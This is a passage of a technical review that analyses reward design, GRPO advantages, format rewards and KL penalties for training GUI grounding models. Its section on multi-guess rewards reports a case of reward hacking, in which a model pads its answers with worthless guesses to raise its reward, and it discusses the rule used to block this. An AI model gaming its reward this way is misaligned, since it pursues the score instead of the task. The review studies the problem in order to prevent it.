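Repeating a training run with different random seeds shows how much scores vary by chance, which helps in judging the smaller gaps. In *GUI-AC*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained with Gaussian rewards and repeated their main runs with three seeds. Their average scores on ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2 had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.45 points. If Tang and colleagues' runs varied by the same amount, the 1.2-point gain from the coverage reward would probably be real, and the gaps of 3 to 5 points almost certainly would be.

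But their tests of *α* suggest their results may be less stable than that. They compared their final setting with three others, which they call the 1σ, 2σ and 3σ principles. The table uses their definitions of these settings and adds the resulting point rewards for the example.

| Setting | Spread | *α* | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | half the width and height | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | about 10⁻⁶³ | 93.3% |
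| 1σ | half the width and height | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | about 10⁻⁶³ | 91.4% |
| 2σ | twice the width and height | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 92.9% |
| 3σ | three times the width and height | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 92.2% |

By these definitions, the final setting and 1σ are the same reward, yet their scores differ by 1.9 points. Tang and colleagues explain the lower score by saying 1σ is too strict, but that can't be the reason if the definitions are correct. Either the definitions contain an error, or two runs with the same reward can differ by more than the benefit Tang and colleagues attribute to the coverage reward.

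The names suggest an error. If 2σ means that each edge of the box is two spreads from the centre, the spread is a quarter of the box's width, not twice its width. For 3σ, it is a sixth. Under that reading, 2σ and 3σ would be narrower than the final setting instead of wider. But 1σ would still be half the width, so the contradiction would remain.

The AAAI conference version (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the same definitions and scores, so it does not settle the matter. It leaves out the tests of the weights and adds a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 91.0% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 37.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

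An *α* of 0.5 is a reasonable starting value, but there is little evidence that it works better than a wider curve, which has clear advantages in theory. With *α* at 2, the point reward for a 16 × 16 icon falls to 0.01 at 97 pixels from the centre instead of 24. The incentive to draw large boxes also weakens, because the same error in pixels is a smaller fraction of the spread. When the predicted centre is 200 pixels from the centre of a 100-pixel target, the box width that maximizes the reward drops from 401 to 127 pixels.

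The drawback of a wider curve is that clicks near the target get almost equal scores. In the group of A, B, C and D, the point reward gives C an advantage of +0.54 with *α* at 2, compared with −0.03 at the original setting. A bonus for hits is therefore even more important with a wider curve.

### When a hit is too easy

The Gaussian point reward can also be used to train models without labelled instructions. In *GUICrafter*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected web pages and phone screenshots and used software to list the elements that a user can click, type in or select. The model gets a general task, such as clicking anything clickable but not a blank area, instead of an instruction for one element.

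Under a hit reward, a click inside any of those elements would earn 1. Fan and colleagues considered this too lenient, because interactive elements often fill much of the screen and the model would receive far more positive rewards than negative ones. If 95% of a model's clicks land on something clickable, all eight clicks in a group earn the same reward about two thirds of the time.

They therefore use the Gaussian point reward for the nearest interactive element. A click at a random place inside an element earns 0.73 on average, and only about a sixth of the element's area earns 0.9 or more. Eight hits now get different scores, and the model has to recognise where an element begins and ends to score well. Preferring the centre is more useful here than with a single labelled target, because it helps distinguish a click aimed at an element from a lucky click on a crowded page.

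The corner problem remains, and it matters for this task. A click just past the middle of an edge earns 0.61, even if it lands on the blank space the model is supposed to avoid. Larger boxes are not a concern because the model predicts points and the reward has no coverage term.

Fan and colleagues multiply the position reward by a reward for the right type of action, so even a perfectly placed click gets no position reward if the task was to type. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 20,000 of these automatically labelled web and desktop examples, which raised its score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 14.1% to 24.4%. This first stage teaches the model what is interactive, but not which element an instruction refers to. They then trained it on 6,795 human-labelled examples, using the same kind of reward for a single target, which raised the score to 33.5%. The human-labelled stage alone gave 30.5%. They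 also ran the first stage with a hit reward for comparison (see "Testing one reward against another").

### Learning new kinds of screens in turn

Two other systems apply the Gaussian rewards to continual learning, in which a model trains on one kind of screen after another, such as phones, then desktops, then web pages. In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) worry that accuracy rewards tie a model too closely to the layouts it is currently training on. Their method, GUI-AiF, keeps the existing reward and adds a bonus for variety among the sampled answers.

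The bonus has two parts. The first is the variance of the predicted centres. The second turns each sampled box into a Gaussian and rewards the boxes for being far apart from one another, as measured by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the logarithm of the Bhattacharyya coefficient. GUI-G2 uses the same coefficient for the opposite purpose, to reward each box for overlapping the target.

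Liu, Kang and colleagues give every answer in a group the same variety bonus. They add it to the advantage because it would have no effect as part of the reward. The bonus reinforces groups with widely spread answers more than groups with similar ones, but it doesn't favour good answers over bad ones within a group. The researchers found that the bonus and the accuracy reward tended to move in opposite directions, as expected, because eight accurate answers to one prompt must be close together.

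The region part also affects box size. With GUI-G2's spreads, halving the width and height of two boxes while keeping their centres the same distance apart quadruples the Bhattacharyya distance between them. So this part favours smaller boxes, which could offset the incentive to draw larger ones, though not in a controlled way.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GUI-G2's reward on phones, then desktops, then web pages scored 80.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. Adding both parts of the bonus raised the score to 83.5%. Adding only the variance of the centres left it at 80.3%, and adding only the region part lowered it to 77.8%. Neither part helped alone, so the 3.2-point gain from using both is hard to explain, and the result needs repeating.

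Lin and colleagues use GUI-G2's two rewards unchanged, with *α* at 0.5 and equal weights, but change how GRPO uses them. They count an answer as a success if it earns at least 60% of the maximum reward, or 1.2 out of 2, and measure "grounding certainty" as the share of successes in a group. When certainty is low, training penalizes high-probability wrong answers more heavily and allows larger increases in the probability of good answers that had low probability. After the three stages, the model trained with this method scored 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2.

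No threshold on the Gaussian reward can separate hits from misses exactly, because some misses score higher than some hits. A box of the right size centred on click C, which is a miss, earns 1.32 and counts as a success. A box of the same size centred on a corner of the button, which is a hit right at the border, earns only 1.15 and counts as a failure. Checking directly whether the centre is inside the target box would avoid both errors. Lin and colleagues also tried thresholds of 40% and 80%, which gave slightly lower scores of 84.5% and 83.8%.

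GUI-G2 is the better source for the coverage reward formula, because GUI-AC subtracts the logarithm that compares the box sizes outside the exponential instead of inside it. When the box size is very wrong, GUI-AC's version can fall below zero, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' own statement that the reward lies between 0 and 1.

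## Checking whether the reward favours wrong clicks

Training with a dense reward can make some misses more likely, even if the reward ranks every hit above every miss. Developers can find such problems before training by working out how the reward would affect a few small groups of clicks. Three such checks need only the reward's formula and a spreadsheet.

### Does a miss get a positive advantage?

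GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's mean, whether or not the click hit. Suppose the model samples eight clicks: one A, one C and six Ds. Under SE-GUI's reward, A scores 2.00, C scores 0.92 and each D scores 0.29, so the mean is 0.58. C misses the button, but its score is above the mean, so it gets an advantage of +0.59.

The table shows the same group under other rewards.

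| Reward | A | C | Each D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| UI-AGILE | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| SE-GUI | +2.47 | +0.59 | −0.51 |
| FDC-Ground | +2.36 | +0.84 | −0.53 |
| GUI-G2, boxes of the right size | +2.14 | +1.23 | −0.56 |
| LPO, location part | +1.87 | +1.58 | −0.58 |

SE-GUI's bonus of 1 guarantees that A scores higher than C, but not that C scores below the mean. With only one hit in this group, the bonus would have to be above 3.7 to put C below the mean. More hits can also put it there. With three A, one C and four D, C's advantage is −0.11. If all eight clicks miss, a bonus of any size has no effect, and the closest miss gets a positive advantage unless all the rewards are equal.

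With any graded reward, a failed attempt can get a positive advantage. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge solutions to coding and maths problems. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures that got a positive advantage.

A reward can also discourage correct clicks. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer can get a negative advantage when the reward combines correctness with other terms. UI-AGILE's reward never favours a miss, but in a group of four A, three B and one D, it gives each B an advantage of −0.51, so training discourages B even though it opens the settings.

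### When rewarding a near miss helps

If C landed on blank space beside the button, the model probably found the right element but misjudged its position, so making C more likely is a useful step. If later clicks scatter around C with a standard deviation of 30 pixels in each direction, about 18% of them hit the button, whereas clicks scattered around D never do. At an 18% hit rate, about 80% of groups of eight clicks contain at least one hit.

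But C might have landed on a "sign out" button next to the settings. The model may then have misread the icon, and training makes it more likely to click "sign out" when asked to open the settings. The distance reward would still draw later clicks towards the target on this screen, but a model that has learned to associate the instruction with the wrong icon will miss again on a screen where the two buttons are far apart or in a different order.

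Distance alone can't separate the two cases. *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of clinical software, treats a miss as an imprecise click on the right element if its distance from the target's centre is within about 3% of the screen's diagonal. On the example screen, 3% is 66 pixels, so C qualifies. In a toolbar with an icon every 24 pixels, a click on the centre of an icon two places from the target would also qualify.

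Clicks on the wrong element seem to be much more common than clicks on blank space. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of ten grounding models on five datasets. On average, about 74% to 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element, depending on the dataset, compared with about 23% to 39% for random clicks. For every model on every dataset, the most common error was a click on an element outside a rectangle three times the width and height of the target. Errors were denser inside that rectangle, but it covers only a small part of the screen.

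Partial credit for these distant elements is close to arbitrary, because the distance between a wrong button and the right one depends on the page's layout rather than on how well the wrong button fits the instruction. This is a good argument against giving much credit for clicks far from the target.

It is less clear that distance rewards cause more clicks on wrong elements. Zhang and colleagues' figures for ScreenSpot-Pro imply that clicks on wrong elements account for 70% of the misses by the 7-billion-parameter SE-GUI model, 64% for GUI-G2 and 79% for GTA1, which was trained with the hit reward. The models also differ in training data, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that partial credit made the problem worse.

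One repair is to keep the partial credit and change the baseline. Garg and colleagues subtract either the group's mean reward or the lowest reward that counts as correct, whichever is higher. For SE-GUI's reward, that minimum would be 1. In the group of one A, one C and six D, the results before any division by the standard deviation are +1.00 for A, −0.08 for C and −0.71 for each D. Training then discourages every miss, though it discourages C only slightly.

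Their results were mixed. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem the model had trained on. Training on coding raised accuracy on maths by 1.5 points, and training on maths raised accuracy on coding by 0.2 points. They did not test the method on clicks. A drawback there is that if every answer in a group misses, all the advantages are negative, so the probability moves to answers that the model did not sample, which could be anywhere on the screen.

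### Does the reward pay for clicking between two candidates?

Suppose a screen has two gear icons, and the model can't tell which one "open settings" refers to. Over many similar training examples, each icon is the target half the time. A good reward should make the model click one of the icons, which gives it a 50% chance of a hit, rather than the empty space between them.

Suppose the icons are half the maximum distance *d*max apart. On the example screen, two icons are this far apart if they are halfway up the screen, 420 pixels to the left and right of its centre. A click on one icon is either 0 or 0.5 *d*max from the target, while a click at the midpoint is always 0.25 *d*max away. The table shows the average rewards.

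| Partial credit | Midpoint | One of the icons | One of the icons, with a hit bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (*d*/*d*max)² | 0.94 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 1 − *d*/*d*max | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| (1 − *d*/*d*max)² | 0.56 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

Without a hit bonus, the first formula gives a higher average reward for a click that never hits than for choosing an icon. SE-GUI's released code uses this formula, and the paper uses the one in the last row. Both add a bonus of 1 for a hit, which raises the average reward for choosing an icon by 0.5, enough to make it the higher of the two under either formula.

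The first formula has this problem even when the model thinks one icon is more likely than the other. Because the formula penalises the square of the distance, the best click without a bonus is the average of the two positions, weighted by their probabilities. If the model is 90% sure of one icon, the best click is 84 pixels from it towards the other, which would miss even a button 100 pixels wide.

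The bonus must be larger when there are more candidates. With four equally likely buttons, one at each corner of the screen, a bonus of 1 only makes clicking a corner as good as clicking the middle under the first formula, with both averaging 0.75.

Gaussian rewards can have the same problem at short range. Suppose two elements of equal size are side by side, almost touching, and each is equally likely to be the target. With GUI-G2's original spread, the point reward averages about 0.61 for a click midway between them and 0.57 for a click at either centre. Once the gap is more than about a tenth of an element's width, clicking a centre has the higher average reward. If the spread is four times as wide (*α* = 2), the midpoint has the higher average until the centres are about 4.4 widths apart. A wider curve therefore gives distant misses more signal but also rewards clicking between elements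 over a longer range. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for a hit would make clicking a centre the better choice at any distance.

These results are calculated rather than observed in trained models, and they assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO does this only roughly, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Hedging is unlikely to be the main error in existing models, since only about 12% to 26% of the wrong clicks in Zhang and colleagues' study landed on the background. The check is most useful for a new reward with a small bonus or none.

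### What happens once every answer hits?

Suppose seven clicks land at the exact centre of the settings button and the eighth lands one pixel to the right. Under SE-GUI's reward, the eighth scores 0.0014 less than the others. After division by the standard deviation, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. Under the hit reward, a single miss alongside seven hits would also get −2.65.

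A hit-or-miss reward cannot magnify small differences like this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to make recommendations, shows that with eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. When a group of eight contains both rewards, its standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies differences by about two to three. In the one-pixel example, the standard deviation is below 0.0005, so dividing by it multiplies differences by more than 2,000.

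As the model improves, every answer hits the target in more of the groups. A reward that favours the centre produces a full-size update from each of these groups, and that update only trains the model to click closer to the centre.

UI-AGILE's results on small targets suggest that it is useful to give some reward for clicking near the centre. But differences of a few pixels in distance from the centre may reflect errors in the label. If the labelled right edge is 6 pixels too far out, the labelled centre moves by 3 pixels, and this can change which hits training encourages.

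*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its test with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and variety of the answers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where the model over-optimises tiny score differences, and calls it "illusory advantage".

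The effect also occurs when every click misses. If all eight clicks land on the same wrong button, the click closest to the target gets a full-size positive advantage, even if it is only a few pixels closer than the others. This may happen often, because models are very likely to click some wrong buttons. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models. Among the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset.

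The small constant that code adds to the standard deviation can decide the result of this check, as it can for distant misses under a Gaussian reward. With a constant of 0.0001, the click one pixel off centre gets −2.17 under the formula in SE-GUI's paper but only −0.004 under the formula in its released code, which gives almost the same reward to all clicks near the centre. A developer should therefore run the check with the constant that the training code uses.

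Several changes can reduce the effect. Measuring distance from the edge of the target gives every hit the same score. Skipping groups in which every answer hits has a similar result. Removing the division keeps a slight preference for the centre but lets the updates shrink as the clicks converge.

### Dropping answers with the wrong sign

Zeng and colleagues noticed that many misses got positive advantages under their distance reward, so they added a correction to FDC-Ground. For each prompt, the model samples answers until one hits or it reaches a limit. The software computes the advantages as usual, then drops every miss with a positive advantage and every hit with a negative one. It trains the model only on the *m* remaining answers with the largest absolute advantages.

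In the group of one A, one C and six D clicks, keeping the four largest advantages by absolute value would select A, C and two D clicks, because C's is +0.84 and D's is −0.53. The sign rule excludes C, so the software keeps A and three D clicks.

The rule applies only to groups that contain both hits and misses. If all eight clicks miss, the closest can still get a large positive advantage, and if all eight hit, training still discourages the clicks furthest from the centre.

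With groups of 16 and *m* = 4, selecting the largest advantages gave 86.7% on ScreenSpot, and adding the sign rule raised this to 88.1%. The gain was 3.9 points on desktop screens, 1.0 on mobile and 0.4 on web pages. Some of the gain may come from sampling until a click hits, since Zeng and colleagues describe the version without the sign rule as selecting by size only.

They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on web examples alone, with *m* = 2 and different group sizes. The table shows the training time and the accuracy on the web part of ScreenSpot.

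| Method | Group size | Text | Icons | All | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 4 | 75.7% | 55.3% | 66.1% | 3.2 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 4 | 80.4% | 62.6% | 72.0% | 2.7 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 8 | 83.0% | 64.1% | 74.1% | 3.0 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 16 | 86.5% | 65.5% | 76.6% | 5.5 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 32 | 84.8% | 66.5% | 76.1% | 8.8 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 64 | 82.1% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 16.0 hours |

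At the same group size as ordinary GRPO, the method improved accuracy by 5.9 points and took 15% less time, because the model trained on only two answers per prompt. Even with groups of eight, it took slightly less time than ordinary GRPO with groups of four.

Accuracy peaked at a group size of 16, although the half-point lead over 32 could easily be chance. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline at larger sizes to outliers. Late in training most clicks hit, so the few misses get very large negative advantages and take up the places among the *m* selected answers. They found that with large groups, the share of hits among the selected answers fell noticeably late in training.

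The arithmetic supports this explanation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the advantages for a group of correct answers with a few failures added. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by *N*, as in the examples here, a single miss among *N* − 1 hits gets an advantage of −√(*N* − 1). That is −2.65 in a group of 8 and −7.94 in a group of 64, where each hit gets +0.13. At a hit rate of 95%, a group of 64 contains at least two misses 84% of the time, compared with 6% for a group of 8. With *m* = 2 and a hit-or-miss reward, both selected answers would be misses whenever the group contains at least two, so the model would learn where not to click but would learn nothing from the 60 or so hits in a group of 64.

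The results for text and icons also fit this explanation. When the group size rose above 16, accuracy fell on text targets, which the model hits more often, and rose slightly on icons. Zeng and colleagues recommend groups about four to eight times as large as *m*. Reserving some of the *m* places for hits might also prevent the decline.

### What the theory of reward shaping guarantees

Reinforcement learning has a classical result on adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add a reward for every move from *s* to the next state *s*′:

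*added reward* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The potential could, for example, be higher closer to a goal. Over a whole episode, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the added rewards come to −Φ(*start*) whatever the learner does. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same constant. The best policy therefore stays the best.

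Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling, can change the best policy unless one knows more about the task.

A click on a screenshot is a one-step task, so the episode ends after the click. The starting state is the screenshot with its instruction. Shaping therefore adds the same reward, −Φ(*start*), to all eight answers, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the mean reward. Shaping with this guarantee can't give C more credit than D, so it can't help a model learn from near misses.

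Treating the distance to the target as a potential does not avoid this problem. A distance reward depends on where the click landed, so the final state would need a non-zero potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a non-zero final potential biases the total reward and can change the best policy.

Partial credit isn't necessarily harmful without a guarantee. With most distance rewards, a model that correctly identifies the target gets the highest reward by clicking its centre, which is a hit. When the target is uncertain, partial credit can change which click is best, as with the two gear icons.

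A large bonus for hits limits how much partial credit can reduce the chance of hitting. Suppose the partial credit is always between 0 and *c*, and a hit earns an extra *b*. The click with the highest average reward can gain at most *c* in partial credit over the click most likely to hit, so its chance of hitting can be lower by at most *c*/*b*. SE-GUI sets both values to 1, which gives a limit of 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing. A bonus of 10 would reduce the limit to 10 percentage points. The larger bonus would not change the rewards in groups where every answer misses, but partial credit would matter less in groups with both hits and misses.

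Shaping can also help where the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem covers only the total reward over an episode, but *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained an agent to maximise the immediate reward of each action. Adding a distance-based potential reward still worked well in the experiments.

The theorem is more useful when a model takes several steps, such as zooming in or moving the pointer, before it clicks. A potential based on distance can then reward each step towards the target without letting the model raise its total reward by moving away and coming back.

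## Setting the format reward and the KL penalty

The rewards described so far score where a click or box lands. Most training recipes add a format reward, and many also add a KL penalty.

### What a format reward checks

Software has to find the coordinates in the model's text before it can score them. For MAI-UI, Zhou and colleagues require the model to put its reasoning and final answer in separate tags, with coordinates that the software can extract. Li and colleagues require only a click point and a box. *GUI-Eyes* (2026), which trains a model to crop and zoom before it clicks, also penalises invalid actions.

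None of these checks depends on what is on the screen. A model that always answered (960, 540), the middle of the example screen, would get the full format reward on every prompt if it used the right tags. Some checks require even less. The strict version in *GuirlVG* requires only a pair of thinking tags followed by a pair of answer tags, so two empty pairs would get the full reward.

A large format reward can favour worse clicks if the answers that hit more often are also more likely to be malformed. As an invented example, suppose 30% of a model's long answers reach the length limit before they give a click, and the rest hit 50% of the time, so long answers hit 35% of the time overall. Short answers are always well formed but hit only 25% of the time. If the format reward and the hit reward are both 1, long answers average 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05 and short ones average 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Long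 answers average more only if the format reward is less than a third of the hit reward.

### When every click misses

Under a hit reward alone, eight misses would normally all get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. Adding a format reward can make their rewards differ. Suppose only four of the eight are well formed. The table shows their advantages for two weights of the format reward, with and without division by the group's standard deviation.

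| Format weight | Divided by standard deviation? | Four well-formed misses | Four malformed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | yes | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | no | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | no | +0.05 | −0.05 |

When format is the only thing that varies within a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of a small format weight. The update then depends entirely on format, and it is as large as the update from four hits and four misses. Li and colleagues set their format weight to 0.1 to keep formatting from dominating accuracy, which works because they don't divide by the standard deviation.

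The update also affects the coordinates, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the four well-formed answers all click "sign out", training makes that wrong click more likely along with the correct tags.

The problem shrinks as the model learns the format. If 1% of answers are malformed, about 92% of groups of eight contain none, so the format reward has no effect on them.

A distance reward also gives different misses different scores, so format is no longer the only thing that separates them, but the relative weights of format and position still matter. In SE-GUI, Yuan and colleagues give format a weight of 1 and position a weight of 2. Suppose click B hits the button but is missing a tag, though the software can still read its coordinates, while click C misses by 10 pixels but is correctly formatted. With both weights set to 1, B would earn 1.93 and C 1.92, so correct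 tags would nearly make up for missing the button. With SE-GUI's weights, B earns 3.86 and C 2.84.

### Does the format reward help?

No published run on clicking seems to show the format score rising while accuracy stalled. In Luo and colleagues' training curves for GUI-R1, the format reward levelled off early, and accuracy then became the main source of differences between answers.

The closest example is from mathematics, where *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on a format reward alone. For about 15 steps it did as well as a model trained on correct answers, but it had barely improved further by step 100. Early gains in accuracy can therefore come from learning to present answers in the required format, so developers should plot the format and accuracy rewards separately.

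*GuirlVG* tested a more forgiving format reward. The strict version gave 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the accuracy reward also required a particular way of writing the coordinates. A single missing tag could cost a good answer both rewards. The soft version adds up points for each part and divides the total by 2:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Opening thinking tag | 1/2 |
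| Closing thinking tag | 1/2 |
| Opening answer tag | 1/3 |
| Closing answer tag | 1/3 |
| Right number of coordinates between the answer tags | 1/3 |

An answer missing only the closing answer tag now gets 0.67 for format, because the code counts coordinates only inside a complete pair of tags. The answer can also earn the accuracy reward, since the software now accepts numbers in any style.

With these changes, accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 79.2% to 79.9%, about nine more correct instructions out of 1,272. Both scores were below the 82.6% from supervised training on the same amount of data. The test changed the prompt, the format reward and how coordinates were read all at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped, if any did.

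Tang and colleagues added a format reward to GUI-G2 that gave 1 for exactly four coordinates in the required form. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 93.2% with it and 93.3% without it. The format reward would have little effect if the model already wrote its boxes correctly, because every answer would then get the same extra reward. An accuracy reward also encourages correct formatting, because software has to read a box to score it, but this isn't always enough. GUI-G1's model lost the required format when trained with *R*Box alone.

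Requiring the model to reason first has a larger effect than checking its coordinates. When Tang and colleagues asked for reasoning and rewarded correct thinking tags, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.7%, and the average answer grew from 16 to 130 tokens. The reasoning is the more likely cause, but the test added the reasoning and the tag reward together. GTA1's format reward, which also required reasoning, had mixed effects. If the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, there may be no tags to check, and *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) omits the format reward for its plain prompt.

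### When the model may give several guesses

The required answer format also determines how many clicks the model can propose. If the code that reads the click accepted any pair of coordinates in an answer, a model could list points all over the screen and nearly always get a hit. Under *GuirlVG*'s soft reward, an answer with extra numbers between the answer tags loses a sixth of the format reward, but a hit would be worth far more than that. The code therefore has to reject or penalize extra points.

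Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiGUI-G1*, allow several guesses on purpose. They want to help a model that is confidently wrong. Asked to search for an object with the camera, for example, it may keep clicking the camera icon and never try Google Lens. Their model writes a list of *N* points in one answer and chooses *N* itself. If the first correct point is number *k* in the list,

*accuracy reward* = 1/√(*N* × *k*) if any point hits, and −1/*N* if none does.

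An answer with a single correct guess gets an accuracy reward of 1. An answer with two guesses gets 0.71 if the first is right and 0.50 if only the second is. A well-formed answer gets 1 more for format, and a malformed one is not scored for accuracy.

This means extra guesses lower the reward when the first one hits, but shrink the penalty when they all miss. One wrong guess scores −1, while eight wrong guesses score only −0.125. The smaller penalty is meant to encourage exploration, but it also rewards adding worthless guesses. The table shows the average accuracy reward when only the first guess has any chance of hitting.

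| Guesses | First guess hits 30% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Adding one worthless guess raises the average whenever the first guess is less than about 63% likely to hit. On hard prompts, the model can gain by adding many such guesses.

Liu and colleagues use another rule to discourage low-effort lists of guesses. If any three points lie on a straight line, the accuracy reward is −1, even if one of the points hits the target. They tested this rule and the other parts of the reward on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, counting only its first guess.

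| Training | Accuracy | At least one guess hits | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.9% | 58.0% | 2.0 |
| One guess only | 47.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Without *k* in the formula | 44.0% | 50.5% | 1.9 |
| Simple reward instead of the formula | 41.4% | 45.5% | 1.9 |
| Without the straight-line rule | 37.0% | 43.8% | 8.2 |

Without the straight-line rule, the model made about eight guesses, and the seven or so extra ones found the target in only another 6.8% of cases, while a single extra guess in the full version added 6.1 points. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. Under the formula, a model with a hit rate of 37% gets the highest reward by adding about 11 worthless guesses, and adding seven is almost as good. The 3-billion-parameter model behaved the same way, with 6.6 guesses and an accuracy of 35.3% instead of 45.2%.

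The rule is crude. Toolbar icons are usually in a row, so three sensible guesses at their centres would lie on one line and score −1 even if the second was right. Without the rule, that answer would have earned 0.41. The rule is also easy to avoid, because it applies only if the triangle between the points has an area of exactly zero, and moving the middle guess down by one pixel changes that. It may work mainly by making a third guess risky, since two points can never break it. This would fit the average of two guesses.

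With the rule in place, allowing several guesses helped on hard prompts. On prompts the starting model had missed in all 16 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to give several guesses hit the target with its first guess 17.4% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the model trained to give one.

### What the KL penalty does

The straight-line rule blocks one particular exploit. A KL penalty works against any large change in the model's output, which makes it a general brake on over-optimising a reward. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's:

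*divergence* = sum over all answers of *new probability* × ln(*new probability* / *starting probability*)

Suppose the starting model clicks the right button half the time and a wrong one the other half. If training raises the right button's share to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. GRPO subtracts a penalty of *β* times the divergence from its objective. With *β* at 0.04, a common setting, the penalty is 0.015, which is small next to typical advantages of about 1.

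The penalty cannot tell a better click from an exploit, so it works only if exploits bring small gains in reward. If training maximised the average reward minus the penalty, it would end with each answer's probability proportional to

*starting probability* × *e*^(*reward*/*β*)

With *β* at 0.04, if one answer earns 1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would grow by a factor of *e*²⁵, or about 70 billion, from its starting value. The penalty would therefore hardly hold back a model learning to hit the target. Under SE-GUI's reward, moving one pixel closer to the centre earns 0.0014 more, which would increase the ratio by a factor of only 1.04.

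Dividing by the standard deviation largely removes this protection. In the earlier one-pixel example, it turned the difference of 0.0014 into a gap of 3 between advantages, and a penalty of 0.04 is weak against that gap.

### How strong the penalty should be

*GuirlVG* has the most direct test for clicking. It trained a model that predicts points for 500 steps, using a hit reward and the soft format reward. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot.

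| Penalty | *β* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.04 | 83.4% |
| None | 0 | 84.7% |
| Fixed | 0.0001 | 85.6% |
| Scaled by reward | 0.0001 | 87.4% |
| Scaled by reward | 0.000001 | 77.5% |

The scaled version multiplies the penalty by the answer's reward divided by 2, the maximum reward. A well-formed hit gets the full penalty, a well-formed miss gets half, and an answer that earns nothing gets none. *GuirlVG* argues that answers with high rewards are the most likely to be over-optimised, but the ordinary penalty may stay small for them if the starting model already gave them a high probability.

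The last row makes the other results hard to trust. Scaling can only weaken the penalty, so a scaled penalty of 0.000001 is almost the same as none, yet that run scored 7.2 points lower than the run with no penalty. *GuirlVG* concludes that a very small *β* harms training, but the run with *β* at 0 contradicts this. Either something else went wrong in the last run, or scores vary a lot by chance. *GuirlVG* reports no repeat runs. In another of its tests, increasing the group size from six to eight lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, which also suggests instability.

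If nearly identical settings can differ by 7 points, the 1.8-point gain from scaling could easily be chance. It would also be surprisingly large for such a small term, since a *β* of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.001 even at a divergence of 10. The results still give some reason to try a *β* below 0.04, since all three runs with *β* at 0 or 0.0001 did better.

Developers have trained good models with very different KL penalty weights. Tang and colleagues used 0.04 for GUI-G2, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.004 for SE-GUI. Li and colleagues set the weight to 0, and the training objective that Zhao and colleagues give for POINTS-GUI-G has no KL term. *GuirlVG* also started from 0.04 and drew on the same open training code as GUI-G2, VLM-R1, so Tang and colleagues may have kept a default.

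The right strength for the KL penalty probably depends on how far training would otherwise move the model. GuirlVG used a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times that of GUI-G2 and GUI-C², so its best setting may not suit them. The reward matters too, since GUI-G1 trained without a KL penalty and its boxes shrank or grew depending on the reward. A penalty might have slowed both changes, because it applies to the numbers that set a box's size even when the reward doesn't depend on that size.

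## Testing one reward against another

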